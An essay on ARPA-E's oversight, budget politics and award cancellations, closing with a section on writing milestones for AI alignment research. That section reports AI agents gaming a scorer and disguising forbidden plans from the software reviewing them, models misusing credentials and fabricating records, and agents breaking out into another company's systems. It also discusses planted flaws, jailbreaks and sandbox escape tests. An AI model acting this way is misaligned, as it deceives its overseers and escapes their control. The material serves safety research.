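Support contractors also handle technical questions, so a team could mistake a contractor's sympathetic comment about a missed milestone for the agency's permission to lower it. ARPA-E accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations. It added a clause to its agreements requiring recipients to get written permission before changing their cost share, and updated its software to track the required audits.

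The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup on the Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer* (2017) covers only one ARPA-E award, along with eight from the department's Office of Science. The ARPA-E recipient, SixPoint Materials, charged a fixed percentage of each employee's time instead of the hours on their timesheets. The auditors calculated that it overcharged by about $42,000 out of $357,000. Its nonprofit partner did 26 percent of the first phase's work, less than the 30 percent the law required. The auditors recommended better training for recipients and recovery of the disputed costs, and ARPA-E agreed.

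The auditors found no problems with how ARPA-E closed out its small-business awards, but only five had ended by then. In a 2012 audit, they had confirmed allegations of conflicts of interest in how the department selected small-business awards, but they did not attribute the conflicts to ARPA-E.

### The 2017 hold on new awards

On April 6, 2017, the energy department's deputy chief of staff told ARPA-E to stop negotiating awards so that the new administration could check whether the department's funding fitted the administration's priorities. The formal review did not begin until May 4, when the chief of staff issued a memorandum. GAO's *New Process to Review Financial Assistance for Research Projects Created Uncertainty* (2018), requested by the senior Democrat on the House science committee, reconstructs these events.

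The review affected 68 ARPA-E awards. A team of department officials considered whether the law required the funding, whether it fitted the administration's priorities, how mature the technology was, and whether others were already paying for it. The team discussed each case without giving scores and released the money in six stages.

| Approval date in 2017 | Total approved so far ($ million) | Days since the order to stop |
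|---|---|---|
| May 18 | 158.3 | 42 |
| June 7 | 229.3 | 62 |
| June 20 | 249.3 | 75 |
| July 24 | 261.8 | 109 |
| August 10 | 262.6 | 126 |
| August 25 | 265.1 | 141 |

If all this money had been on hold since April 6, the average dollar would have been held for about 54 days. ARPA-E aims to finish negotiating an award in about 100 days, so the hold would have lengthened a typical negotiation by about half. The department canceled one ARPA-E funding call, for technology that shows lifelike 3D images of people in other places, partly because private companies were already funding the technology. Applicants had submitted full proposals, but ARPA-E had not yet selected any.

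GAO interviewed 10 of the 68 award recipients. All ten said they might have to extend their schedules, and nine had delayed hiring. One company laid off two of its 15 employees, and others then left. Another team lost two months of a three-month planting season. Four teams put off buying equipment, and one had already spent about $10,000 and 150 hours of labor that it could not yet bill. GAO chose the ten for variety rather than at random, so the interviews don't show how common each effect was among all 68 recipients.

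The department had decided early in the review to honor its commitments to teams that ARPA-E had already selected, but the teams generally did not know this. ARPA-E asked the deputy chief of staff three times what it could tell them and never got permission to send the message it had drafted. The original order to stop was given orally, and officials in the office that coordinated the review said they were not aware of it, so GAO had to rely on ARPA-E's account.

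GAO made no recommendations. The department moved its next review ahead of the publication of funding calls, so that any delay would come before teams had applied. GAO found that the hold did not break the law on withholding funds, but it separately reported that the department had withheld $91 million.

### Missing site visits

ARPA-E requires recipients to manufacture products based on their inventions substantially in the United States. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) examines how well the agency enforces this requirement. The auditors selected 20 awards that had produced 62 inventions.

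ARPA-E's policy called for site visits, typically at least twice a year. Staff had made no visits for seven of the 20 awards, and they said they had made visits for two others but could not produce a record. They cited Covid travel restrictions and the 2019 government shutdown. They had also treated some software projects as a low priority for visits after the restrictions eased. The auditors objected that the policy did not list these as acceptable reasons and did not specify where to record a visit.

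The auditors also found that ARPA-E did not check what recipients reported about the use of their inventions. Recipients must file these reports for at least ten years, and the program director who knew the project has usually left before that period ends. Reports were missing for six of the 62 inventions. The auditors found no inventions that recipients had failed to disclose. They selected the awards by judgment rather than at random, so their results can't be used to estimate rates for the whole agency.

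ARPA-E agreed with the auditors' only recommendation, which was to follow and strengthen its monitoring procedures. It revised its policy to explain when visits matter most, when a virtual meeting may be better, and how to document a visit.

The same audit summarizes a 2024 GAO report on foreign companies acquiring technology developed with the department's money. GAO found that national laboratories and universities handled this risk inconsistently, partly because the department gave them no guidance. This finding applies to the whole department rather than to ARPA-E's awards in particular.

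### What a discretionary decision needs on file

In its three audits between 2011 and 2017, the Inspector General questioned a total of about $870,000 in costs. Neither auditor's findings address whether program directors explained why they chose particular projects. Such choices are routine at ARPA-E, where about half of funded projects would not have been selected by score alone. A later program director or auditor would need three kinds of written reasons to understand these choices.

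When a program director chooses a proposal over one that scored higher, the director should write a note in the file comparing the two. The note should give reasons that another expert can check, such as "The applicant's new test data answer the reviewer's objection about corrosion, and no other proposal avoids lithium." "Greater potential impact" is too vague because it could justify almost any choice. The director should write the note before the award is made, for the same reason that the procurement official wanted exceptions on costs settled in advance.

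When a program director changes a milestone, the file should include the old target, the new one and the evidence for the change, so that a later reader can tell whether the equipment was late or the idea didn't work. According to the National Academies, ARPA-E's database of new and deleted milestones records the category of each one, such as cost or schedule, but not the reason for the change.

When a program director continues a red project, the most useful thing to record is a prediction of whether it will recover. Suppose program directors continue 50 red projects and give each a 60 percent chance of leaving red within two quarters. If they are right, about 30 will do so. If the projects are independent and the predictions are accurate, the chance that 20 or fewer recover is below 1 percent. A count of only 20 would therefore show the agency that its program directors are too optimistic,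 without anyone having to judge whether a particular project deserved its extra time.

### Whether records turn judgment back into scoring

The main objection to such rules is that they could discourage the discretion they are supposed to document. If program directors must write two pages to justify each project they fund against the scores, a director who promotes five projects has to write ten pages that following the ranking would have avoided. Following the ranking is also safer in an audit, because a score is easy to verify. An agency could remove part of this incentive by requiring the same short explanation for every funded project.

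Rules also tend to get longer. Skipping a visit to a purely computational project may have been a sensible use of a program director's time, since there is little equipment to inspect. However, the 2026 audit treated it as a departure from policy, and ARPA-E responded by listing more of the circumstances in which visits matter. The new policy still leaves room for judgment, but if every unlisted exception makes the list longer, program directors may eventually spend their effort matching cases to it.

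A required explanation can also become a formality. The Office of Science's policy allowed it to waive an award's final paperwork only for specific reasons. The 2017 audit found that it had waived the paperwork for 20 awards and explained 19 of those waivers with the same standard wording, which did not address each award's circumstances. A program director with 20 projects could easily use standard wording to explain milestone changes too.

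Frank records can also be used against the people who write them. One company told ARPA-E how much time an award would save, and House staff used that statement as an example of duplication. Program directors who expect hostile readers may record the reason easiest to defend instead of the one that persuaded them.

None of the audits tested whether documentation rules make program directors more cautious, but ARPA-E could find out from its own data. It could repeat Goldstein and Kearney's estimate of how strongly review scores predict selection, before and after a new rule takes effect. If scores predicted selection much more strongly afterward, the rule would probably be pushing program directors to follow them. That could still be an improvement if the choices they gave up were ones they could not justify, so the agency would also need to compare how the projects turned out.

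## Political tolerance of failed projects and attempts to abolish the agency

Congress and the president decide whether ARPA-E gets funding, while auditors can question how it spends the money. President Trump proposed abolishing the agency in all four budget requests of his first term, and Congress refused each time. In his second term, he proposed a deep cut instead.

### Budgets and proposals to end them

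The table covers selected years. *Federal Energy RD&D* (Cunliff and Nguyen, 2021), a think-tank briefing that favors a larger ARPA-E, reports the appropriations for fiscal 2016 to 2021. The figures in the table's last two rows come from a summary of a House bill in Hill Heat's *Markup of FY26 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Bill* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Proposal by the president to abolish or sharply cut ARPA-E | Appropriation ($ million) |
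|---|---|---|
| 2009 | None | 415, including 400 of stimulus money |
| 2016 | None | 291 |
| 2017 | None | 306 |
| 2018 | Abolish | 353 |
| 2019 | Abolish | 366 |
| 2020 | Abolish | 425 |
| 2021 | Abolish | 427 |
| 2022 | None (requested 500) | 450 |
| 2025 | None | 460 |
| 2026 | Cut by 57 percent, to about 200 | 350 in the House subcommittee's bill |

Congress raised ARPA-E's budget by 40 percent over the four years in which the president wanted to close the agency. But it has also appropriated less than it authorized. The Energy Act of 2020 authorized $435 million for fiscal 2021, and Congress appropriated nearly all of it. For fiscal 2025, the act authorized $761 million, and Congress appropriated about 60 percent of that.

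The House bill for fiscal 2026 would have given ARPA-E $150 million more than the president wanted, but 24 percent less than the year before. For fiscal 2027, the department requested project money that remains available until ARPA-E spends it, which an agency about to close would not need.

### The money withheld in 2017

In May 2017 the president asked Congress to cancel $46 million that ARPA-E had not yet committed to projects, and to let the agency spend another $45 million on shutting down by mid-2019. Although Congress had agreed to neither request, the energy department told ARPA-E to hold back all $91 million. This hold was separate from that year's hold on 68 awards.

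GAO's *Impoundment of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Appropriation Resulting from Legislative Proposals* (2017) found that the Department of Energy broke the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 by withholding ARPA-E's money. A president who wants to cancel appropriated money must send Congress a special message, and must release the money unless Congress passes a bill canceling it within 45 legislative days. The president had sent no message. The department's lawyers acknowledged only that there had been "limited oral conversations" about withholding money. The department released all the money before GAO ruled in December 2017, so GAO took no further action under the act.

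The $91 million was about 30 percent of that year's appropriation. ARPA-E's project money does not expire, so the agency lost time in the delay but not the money. If the money had been available for only one year, the department could have ended the funding just by waiting.

GAO investigated in response to a request. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *GAO Finds Trump Administration Illegally Withheld ARPA-E Funds*, an earlier request from their senior member led the department to release fiscal 2016 money in June 2017. That earlier request may have helped, but the department had already begun approving held awards in May.

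### The arguments for and against the agency

The first Trump administration argued that private investors should take the risks of bringing new energy technology to market and the government should limit itself to early research. In 2012, House committee staff had alleged that some of ARPA-E's money paid for work that investors had already funded.

Supporters reply that companies invest too little in research because they cannot keep all of its benefits. Suppose a project costs $3 million and would produce $10 million in benefits, but competitors would copy the result and leave the inventor with only $2 million. No company would pay for the project, even though the public would gain a net $7 million. This argument supports public research funding in general. To defend ARPA-E in particular, supporters also have to show that other public programs would not fund the project. The Bipartisan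 Policy Center's *ARPA-E Funding Certainty Matters* makes this claim, citing the National Academies' finding that ARPA-E funds projects that no one else is funding.

Supporters and critics of ARPA-E can cite the same investment figures. By March 2021 the agency had spent $2.6 billion on over 1,000 projects, and 177 of them had attracted more than $4.9 billion from private investors, or about $28 million each. Cunliff and Nguyen call this a big return. A critic could answer that investors who put in $28 million might also have paid for the first $3 million, roughly what ARPA-E spent on an average project. The total can't settle this, because it doesn't show what investors would have done without ARPA-E.

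The critics' case is stronger for technology closer to the market. In 2020 ARPA-E started SCALEUP, which gives larger awards to teams that have already succeeded with ARPA-E money. Its first ten projects received $70 million in total. Cunliff and Nguyen think such awards are necessary because a typical ARPA-E award is too small to turn a prototype into a commercial product. But investors are most likely to fund teams that already have a working prototype.

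Neither side says much about failed projects. The Bipartisan Policy Center lists papers, patents, new companies and private funding, and mentions failure mainly to say that the agency's metrics let it end underperforming projects "with confidence". But ARPA-E has ended few projects early. News reports in May 2015 that it had canceled 21 projects did the agency no visible damage, since its appropriation rose from $291 million in fiscal 2016 to $306 million in fiscal 2017. This is weak evidence that Congress tolerates failure, because most members may not have noticed the cancellations.

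### How the threat of abolition affects management

ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of a project at the start because it might have no budget the next year. Suppose an agency receives $300 million a year and funds three-year projects that cost $0.8 million a year. If it pays one year at a time, it can support 125 projects in their first year, 125 in their second and 125 in their third:

375 × $0.8 million = $300 million.

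If Congress then gives the agency nothing, 250 unfinished projects lose their funding. If it instead sets aside $2.4 million for each new project, the agency can still start 125 a year, and every project it has started can finish.

This protection makes the agency less flexible. In the example, it ends every year with $300 million promised to projects but not yet paid out, and it cannot spend this money on a better idea that comes up later.

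Full funding also gives an agency that fears abolition a reason to commit its money quickly instead of waiting for better proposals. The $91 million withheld in 2017 was money that ARPA-E had not allocated to any award. The agency has a similar reason not to stop weak projects, because the money it recovers becomes uncommitted again, and a hostile administration can withhold that more easily than money under contract. There is no direct evidence that these incentives have influenced ARPA-E's decisions, but they conflict with the idea that the agency should stop failing projects and spend the savings elsewhere.

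Setting aside three years of money does not help a technology that needs nine. DARPA can reasonably expect a budget every year, so it can plan to follow one program with another. ARPA-E can't promise a team a second award, however good the first results are. If there were an 80 percent chance that money was available each time a team needed a new three-year award, a nine-year effort would have a

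0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

chance of getting through both renewals, even if the research went perfectly. Cunliff and Nguyen recommend a trust fund for ARPA-E, paid for with part of the revenue from oil and gas production on federal land. This would make long programs safer, although Congress could still change the law that created the fund.

The Bipartisan Policy Center argues that doubts about ARPA-E's future do harm even when its budget survives, partly by making it harder to recruit talented people. The Center gives no recruitment figures, but the claim is plausible because ARPA-E hires people for three years and expects them to spend up to half that time designing a program. Someone who joins in a year when the president wants to close the agency may finish the design and find there is no money to carry it out.

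### Whether pressure for early results makes selection safer

An agency that has to defend its existence every year needs successes it can show now. Adam Russell, who managed programs at DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, predicts that this pressure will push an agency toward problems with ready solutions. His essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, calls this tendency "solvationism". Russell faced this pressure himself in 2022 while temporarily leading ARPA-H, a new health research agency. He writes that many of an ARPA's own supporters want major new technology within months.

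Russell reports an unofficial consensus that between 5 and 30 percent of an ARPA's programs should succeed. With a rate of 15 percent, the chance that none of an agency's first ten programs succeeds is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20.

One well-run new agency in five would therefore have no successes after ten programs, even if every success were visible immediately. At a success rate of 5 percent, the chance of having none rises to 60 percent. Larger agencies are much safer. ARPA-E had 42 active programs in 2021, and about six of them would succeed at a rate of 15 percent. ARPA-E's bigger problem is that an energy technology can take decades to succeed, while Congress sets the agency's budget every year.

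The evidence that this pressure has changed ARPA-E's choices is weak. In Carson and colleagues' experiment, biomedical researchers who had to cut a budget tended to drop the projects that divided reviewers. But their choices were hypothetical ones about NIH grants, and they were responding to a budget cut, whereas ARPA-E's budget grew while the president was trying to abolish it. ARPA-E started SCALEUP during the same years, and SCALEUP's later-stage projects should produce visible results sooner. But the program also addressed an old complaint that ARPA-E's teams could not get their inventions to market, so ARPA-E had a reason to start it even without political pressure.

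ARPA-E's own records could provide a better test of whether the threat of abolition made project selection more cautious. Goldstein and Kearney found that program directors in the agency's early years favored proposals with a champion among the reviewers. If the threat made selection more cautious, this preference should have weakened after May 2017, and low scores from individual reviewers should have counted for more. The comparison would show whether selection changed, but it could not isolate the effect of politics, because the subjects of the programs and the people running them, among other things, changed at the same time.

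Russell proposes a more direct method, estimating each project's risk at the start and tracking how many fail. If an agency became more cautious, its estimated risks would decline. He admits that publishing a failure rate would expose the agency to criticism.

### Three different events that people call failure

A battery team that misses its target for energy density has had a technical failure, which is evidence about the design if the team tested it properly. ARPA-E's power to end projects is meant for such failures.

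A company may also go out of business after its technology worked. The transistors in the SWITCHES program could meet every technical target and still have no manufacturer. Such a failure is evidence about demand, competitors or the company's management, and it may justify changing how ARPA-E prepares teams for the market. It does not show that the research was bad, and another company may later use the result.

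Finally, a new administration may cancel an award because it has different priorities, so a cancellation is not evidence of whether the technology works. The Business Download, a news site, describes an $8 million award to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution for assessing wind power off New England. The energy department canceled it in October 2025, when the project was in its fifth and final year and had already spent most of the money. According to EFI Foundation's *Unpacking DOE's October Award Cancellations* (2025), 165 of the 321 awards canceled that month were due to end in 2025 anyway. Counting canceled awards as failed research would include many projects that were nearly finished.

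Records should distinguish technical, commercial and political failures, because each has a different remedy. Stricter milestones might reduce what ARPA-E spends on unsound designs, but they would not save a company with no customers or a project that the president dislikes.

### The 2025 cancellations

The Department of Energy's 2025 cancellations included ARPA-E. The department's *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion* (2025) names it among the six offices that had issued the 321 canceled awards. The Business Download, a secondary source, counts one ARPA-E award among them, to the University of Illinois for software to design floating offshore wind turbines. This is consistent with a list from House Appropriations Committee Democrats (2025), which includes several canceled awards to the university.

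The Department of Energy said the projects were uneconomic, were a poor investment for taxpayers and did too little to meet the country's energy needs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright added that the previous administration had rushed many awards through in its final months with inadequate documentation. The department had made 26 percent of the 321 awards between the 2024 election and the inauguration.

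The government later gave a different account in court, after the city of Saint Paul and five organizations sued over seven canceled awards worth $27.6 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), 315 of the cancellations announced in October were new, because the department had ended the other six awards months earlier. One recipient was in Canada, and all the others were in states that had voted against Trump in 2024. The government admitted that location in a "Blue State" was "a primary reason" for including an award in the October notices, and that comparable awards elsewhere had received no such notice.

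Judge Amit Mehta ruled in January 2026 that this violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. He accepted that the department could align its grants with its priorities, but found no rational connection between those priorities and how a recipient's state had voted. He canceled the termination notices for the seven awards. In April he refused to forbid similar future terminations, because the recipients had their grants back and could not show that another injury was imminent, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright*.

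On June 11, Mehta overturned the cancellation of 11 more awards, worth $82.1 million. ExchangeMonitor's *Federal judge overturns DOE's cancellation of several clean energy grants* (2026) reports that the government accepted the same facts as in the first case. Neither ruling appears to cover the Illinois award, since the university was not a plaintiff in the first case and the projects in the second were in other states.

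Wright denies that politics influenced the department's review. He told a House committee that the first ruling concerned only the choice of which cancellations to announce, and that his department had not made that choice. The government's admission is consistent with this, because it refers to which decisions went into the October notices. A longer list that circulated on October 7 could also support him, though the department did not confirm that it was genuine. According to Latitude Media's *Which awards does DOE plan to cut*, the list contained 647 awards, and those missing from the first list were in states of both kinds.

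His account is harder to reconcile with what happened to the two groups afterward. In April 2026 the department told Congress which awards it planned to keep or modify. Based on Clean Air Task Force's counts, it chose 268 of the 308 awards that had appeared only on the unofficial list (87 percent), but just 16 of the 340 on the announced list (5 percent). If the department had judged all of them by the same standards and found them all unfit, it is odd that it then decided to keep or modify most of the awards it had not publicly canceled. Part of the gap may be administrative, because an award is harder to restore once its recipient has received a termination notice. The department had not said what would happen to the awards it left out.

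The fate of ARPA-E's awards is only partly clear. The Business Download counts five of them, worth $46 million, on the unofficial list. The Illinois award was presumably among the five, because the awards that Latitude Media found only on the first list all came from other offices. The department planned to keep or modify two of the five. If these counts are right, one of the other three was canceled and two remained unresolved. The department's April list also included three ARPA-E awards that were on neither earlier list.

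These are small numbers for an agency that had 393 active projects in 2021. The small size of ARPA-E's awards may have protected them. In May 2025 the department had asked for more information on 179 awards worth $15 billion, an average of $84 million each, and few ARPA-E awards reach a quarter of that. The direct damage to ARPA-E was therefore slight, but its teams now know that a project can be terminated even if its full cost has been set aside to protect it from cuts in the next year's budget.

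Congress has tried to limit such cancellations. In the statement accompanying its fiscal 2026 spending act, it told the department not to end, renegotiate or rescope an award because priorities have changed, unless it follows its published procedures. Such statements usually do not bind an agency as the text of a law does. ARPA-E could still end a project that missed a go/no-go milestone, because the restriction covers changes in goals and priorities, not poor results.

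### Intelligible failure, tested on one project

Russell argues that an ARPA should make its failures "intelligible" by planning risky projects so that people learn something useful even if the projects fail. He distinguishes technical failures from mistakes. A team that tries a promising chemistry and finds that it cannot work has had a technical failure, but has not necessarily made a mistake. An agency with no technical failures may be making the mistake of playing it safe.

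Russell wants agencies to record what their program managers predict, examine afterward what went right and wrong, and use the results to test common beliefs about how an ARPA should work. They would judge a decision by the process behind it as well as by the outcome. He expects at least a few of his own predictions to be wrong and suggests ways to test them.

He also explains that agencies avoid this because critics cannot attack them over failures they have not recorded, and an ARPA has few career officials to defend it, since most of its staff leave after a few years. But an agency without such records can't show how its failures contribute to its mission, and its staff have less reason to take risks.

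24M's battery project is a useful test because the company gave up its original idea, a flow battery for cars, within three months.

The people involved understood why the project failed. The company's cost analysis had shown that flowing the slurry wasn't worthwhile because it stored so much energy. This general result could guide other designs, and 24M used it to choose thick electrodes instead. If the team had reported only that its prototype performed badly, nobody would have known whether to change the pump, the slurry or the whole idea.

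Outsiders learned much less. The National Academies do not give the original milestone figures, so a reader cannot tell what result would have counted against the flow battery. 24M kept the change quiet for five years, so another company could have spent those years and public money on an idea that 24M had already rejected.

The project's later success also doesn't show that the decision to fund it was sound. If the thick electrodes had failed too, the cost analysis would have been just as informative, but the project would probably not have become one of the National Academies' success stories. By Russell's standard, the decision should get the same credit either way.

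ARPA-E could have come closer to his standard by writing down, before the work began, the amount of stored energy above which making the slurry flow would no longer be worthwhile. It could then have published the finding once the company had applied for its patents. 24M's frankness with its program director depended on secrecy, so immediate publication might have ended it. A delay of two or three years would have come too late for most of the other car battery teams, but in time for the people designing the next battery program.

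## Which parts of alignment research can be written as milestones

A program director for alignment research would also want a number that shows when an idea has failed, like the one ARPA-E could have set for 24M's flow battery. But most alignment research concerns large AI models, and whether a model reliably does what people intend is much harder to measure than the price of a battery.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Researchers can't safely give an advanced model the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to measure something else, such as how often the model lies in a staged test, and then judge how closely this relates to the behavior they care about. The paper calls a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, and "fuzzy" if it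 has no clear criteria. Running the staged test is fairly crisp, but deciding what the result means for a more powerful model is fuzzy.

### What a usable milestone needs

A milestone that decides whether a team keeps its funding should meet four conditions:

- It measures a quantity tied to the final goal. BEEST's price per kilowatt-hour qualified because drivers would not buy electric cars with expensive batteries.
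- The team cannot easily reach the number without doing the work. A measured weight is better in this respect than a projected factory cost.
- The result arrives during the project, while the agency still has money to withhold.
- The program director can learn something from a miss. In the earlier example of a $3 million project, stopping after a miss made sense only if good projects missed less than about half as often as bad ones.

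The table drafts one milestone for each of five kinds of alignment research. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of research | Draft milestone |
|---|---|
| Reducing a named misbehavior | Within a year, close half the gap to a perfect score on a deception test the team has not seen, with no measurable loss of general ability |
| Auditing | Within a year, find at least 8 of 10 flaws that another team has planted, one in each of 10 models, naming no more than two suspected flaws per model |
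| Interpretability | Within 18 months, find the part of a model that produces a chosen behavior, and show that disabling it removes the behavior in 90 percent of new cases but changes under 5 percent of unrelated answers |
| Formal verification | Within two years, produce a computer-checked proof that the software enclosing a model never lets it open an outside network connection |
| Theory | Within 18 months, prove that a proposed way of supervising stronger models works under stated assumptions, or publish a counterexample |

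### Reducing a named misbehavior

Some research already uses targets like the first one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to reduce ten known failures in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request so that the model complies. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic.

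Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read each other's findings and build on them.

The score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

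gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A training method that raises a model's honesty from 40 percent of test cases to 70 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 0.55 but a geometric mean of 0.32. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

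For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly carried over to Petri, an open-source tool that stages conversations designed to bring out misbehavior, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

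The comparison with people overstates the agents' advantage. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above the true value. Scoring by geometric mean also put people at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, and an idea that greatly improved results on two tests but did nothing on a third scored zero.

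For writing milestones, the speed of the feedback matters more than who won. A team could learn within days whether a method worked, and a program director could check the claim on a hidden test. A milestone based on only one test would be a poor one, because when the agents in the study optimized against a single test, their improvements did not generalize.

Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. A program director can deal with that by requiring a fresh measurement at the end. Eight other cases are more worrying because the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the software that reviewed it. None of the methods that the researchers reported as the best for a failure came from cheating.

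Such targets also seem to work beyond this one study. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reduced named failures, including sycophancy and political bias, with an automated system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers evidence closer to real use. It describes a model that misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behavior once the model was back in use. This is the link to the final goal that a milestone needs, although OpenAI is assessing its own work.

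The draft milestone doesn't work when nobody has listed the important failure in advance. OpenAI could write its new tests only after the model had misbehaved. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a limit of their approach, because an agent has nothing to optimize against without a test. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fairly describes the failures this kind of milestone suits.

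One of their experiments used a model closer to those that companies release. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which raised the early version's Petri score to 65 percent. The released version scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet had been optimizing for the Petri score, so this result lacks the independent check that the main experiments had.

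### Finding planted flaws

An auditor looks for problems that nobody has named in advance. This makes it hard to set a milestone, because when an auditor finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a flaw. Planting a flaw solves this because the right answer is known. For example, one team could train a model to give worse advice whenever a user mentions a certain company, and a second team would have to discover this. Researchers have started to build tests this way, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark for detecting and fixing sabotage in machine learning code.

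The draft milestone limits the number of suspected flaws an auditor can list per model, because otherwise the auditor could list every imaginable flaw and always be right. The milestone is also reasonably informative. A team that can find 80 percent of the flaws will miss the target of 8 out of 10 about 32 percent of the time through bad luck, while a team that can find only half will miss it about 95 percent of the time. Since the good team misses about a third as often, a miss could justify stopping the project under the earlier rule.

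It breaks if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and an audit finds nothing. If audits detect 80 percent of serious flaws, the remaining chance is

0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2 percent.

If the auditors find 80 percent of planted flaws but only 20 percent of natural ones, the chance that a flaw remains is about 8 percent, and the audit has shown very little. A model might learn a natural flaw gradually, in thousands of situations, while a planted one comes from a short, deliberate round of training.

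Companies' own audits have a mixed record. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that search for misbehavior by changing a task, watching how the model responds and trying again. The agents caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for such behavior, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. Incidents like these give auditors natural flaws to practice on. A program director could ask a new team to audit the old model without telling them what the model later did, provided the incident hasn't been in the news.

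### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out how it produces its answers, and their findings can have practical uses. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents working on jailbreaks combined ordinary safety training with edits to a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that earlier researchers had linked to refusing requests. Others can test a claim to have found such a pattern by changing it and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

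The draft milestone asks for this kind of test and adds a check on unrelated answers, because damaging a large part of the network would remove almost any behavior. But a team could pass it without understanding much about the model. A mechanic who pulls out a fuse and finds that the radio stops has learned where the power comes from, not how a radio works. The team would also be studying a behavior that people can already see. Alignment researchers most want interpretability to detect intentions that a model has not acted on, and nobody has a set of real models whose intentions are already known to test against.

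A missed milestone is also hard to interpret. The method may be poor, or the behavior may be spread so widely through the network that there is no separate part to find. A program director could partly solve this by first testing the method on a model with a mechanism planted in a known place. If the method fails there, its failure on an ordinary model isn't surprising.

A target based on usefulness might be better. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire will work inside OpenAI, analyzing models during training to find faults. Such a team's milestone could be to flag at least three real problems before the ordinary tests do. This is closer to the final goal, but the team can meet it only if enough problems turn up during the project.

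### Formal verification

A formal proof covers cases that nobody could test. If a model reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages just 100 fragments long, and a proof could cover all of them. A computer can check each step of the proof, so an argument that merely looks convincing will not pass. This matters because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, current AI systems produce compelling but false proofs.

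No other kind of alignment research has such a secure test, but someone also has to be able to state the property mathematically. That is possible for "never opens an outside network connection", at least for the software, but nobody knows how to do it for "never deceives its user". The draft milestone therefore covers the model's enclosure rather than the model.

The enclosure is still worth having. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its models in isolated environments and has its strongest models try to escape from them. A proof that the software is secure could replace some of that trial and error. But OpenAI concluded from the incident that it should not rely on isolation alone. Such a proof doesn't rule out an employee setting up the software wrongly, and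 a model that cannot reach the internet can still give its users harmful advice.

A missed milestone can mean different things depending on why the team missed it. If the team finds a way out of the enclosure while attempting the proof, it has learned something valuable even without a proof. If it runs out of time, the program director can't tell whether the enclosure is unsafe or the proof is just long.

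### Theory

Theorists study problems such as how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues think debate may not be enough, because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.

A theorist could try to prove that a version of debate handles this problem under certain assumptions. Either a proof or a counterexample would meet the draft milestone, so a team can meet it by showing that the idea doesn't work. However, the team chooses the assumptions. If it assumes a judge who never makes mistakes, the theorem may be easy to prove and useless in practice. Another expert can check the proof, but has to use judgment to decide whether the assumptions are close enough to reality.

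A whole program can also meet all its milestones while relying on a mistaken theory. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists believed light waves traveled through. A funder then could have paid for careful calculations of the aether's density and stiffness, and every team might have delivered on time. Physicists abandoned the aether only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

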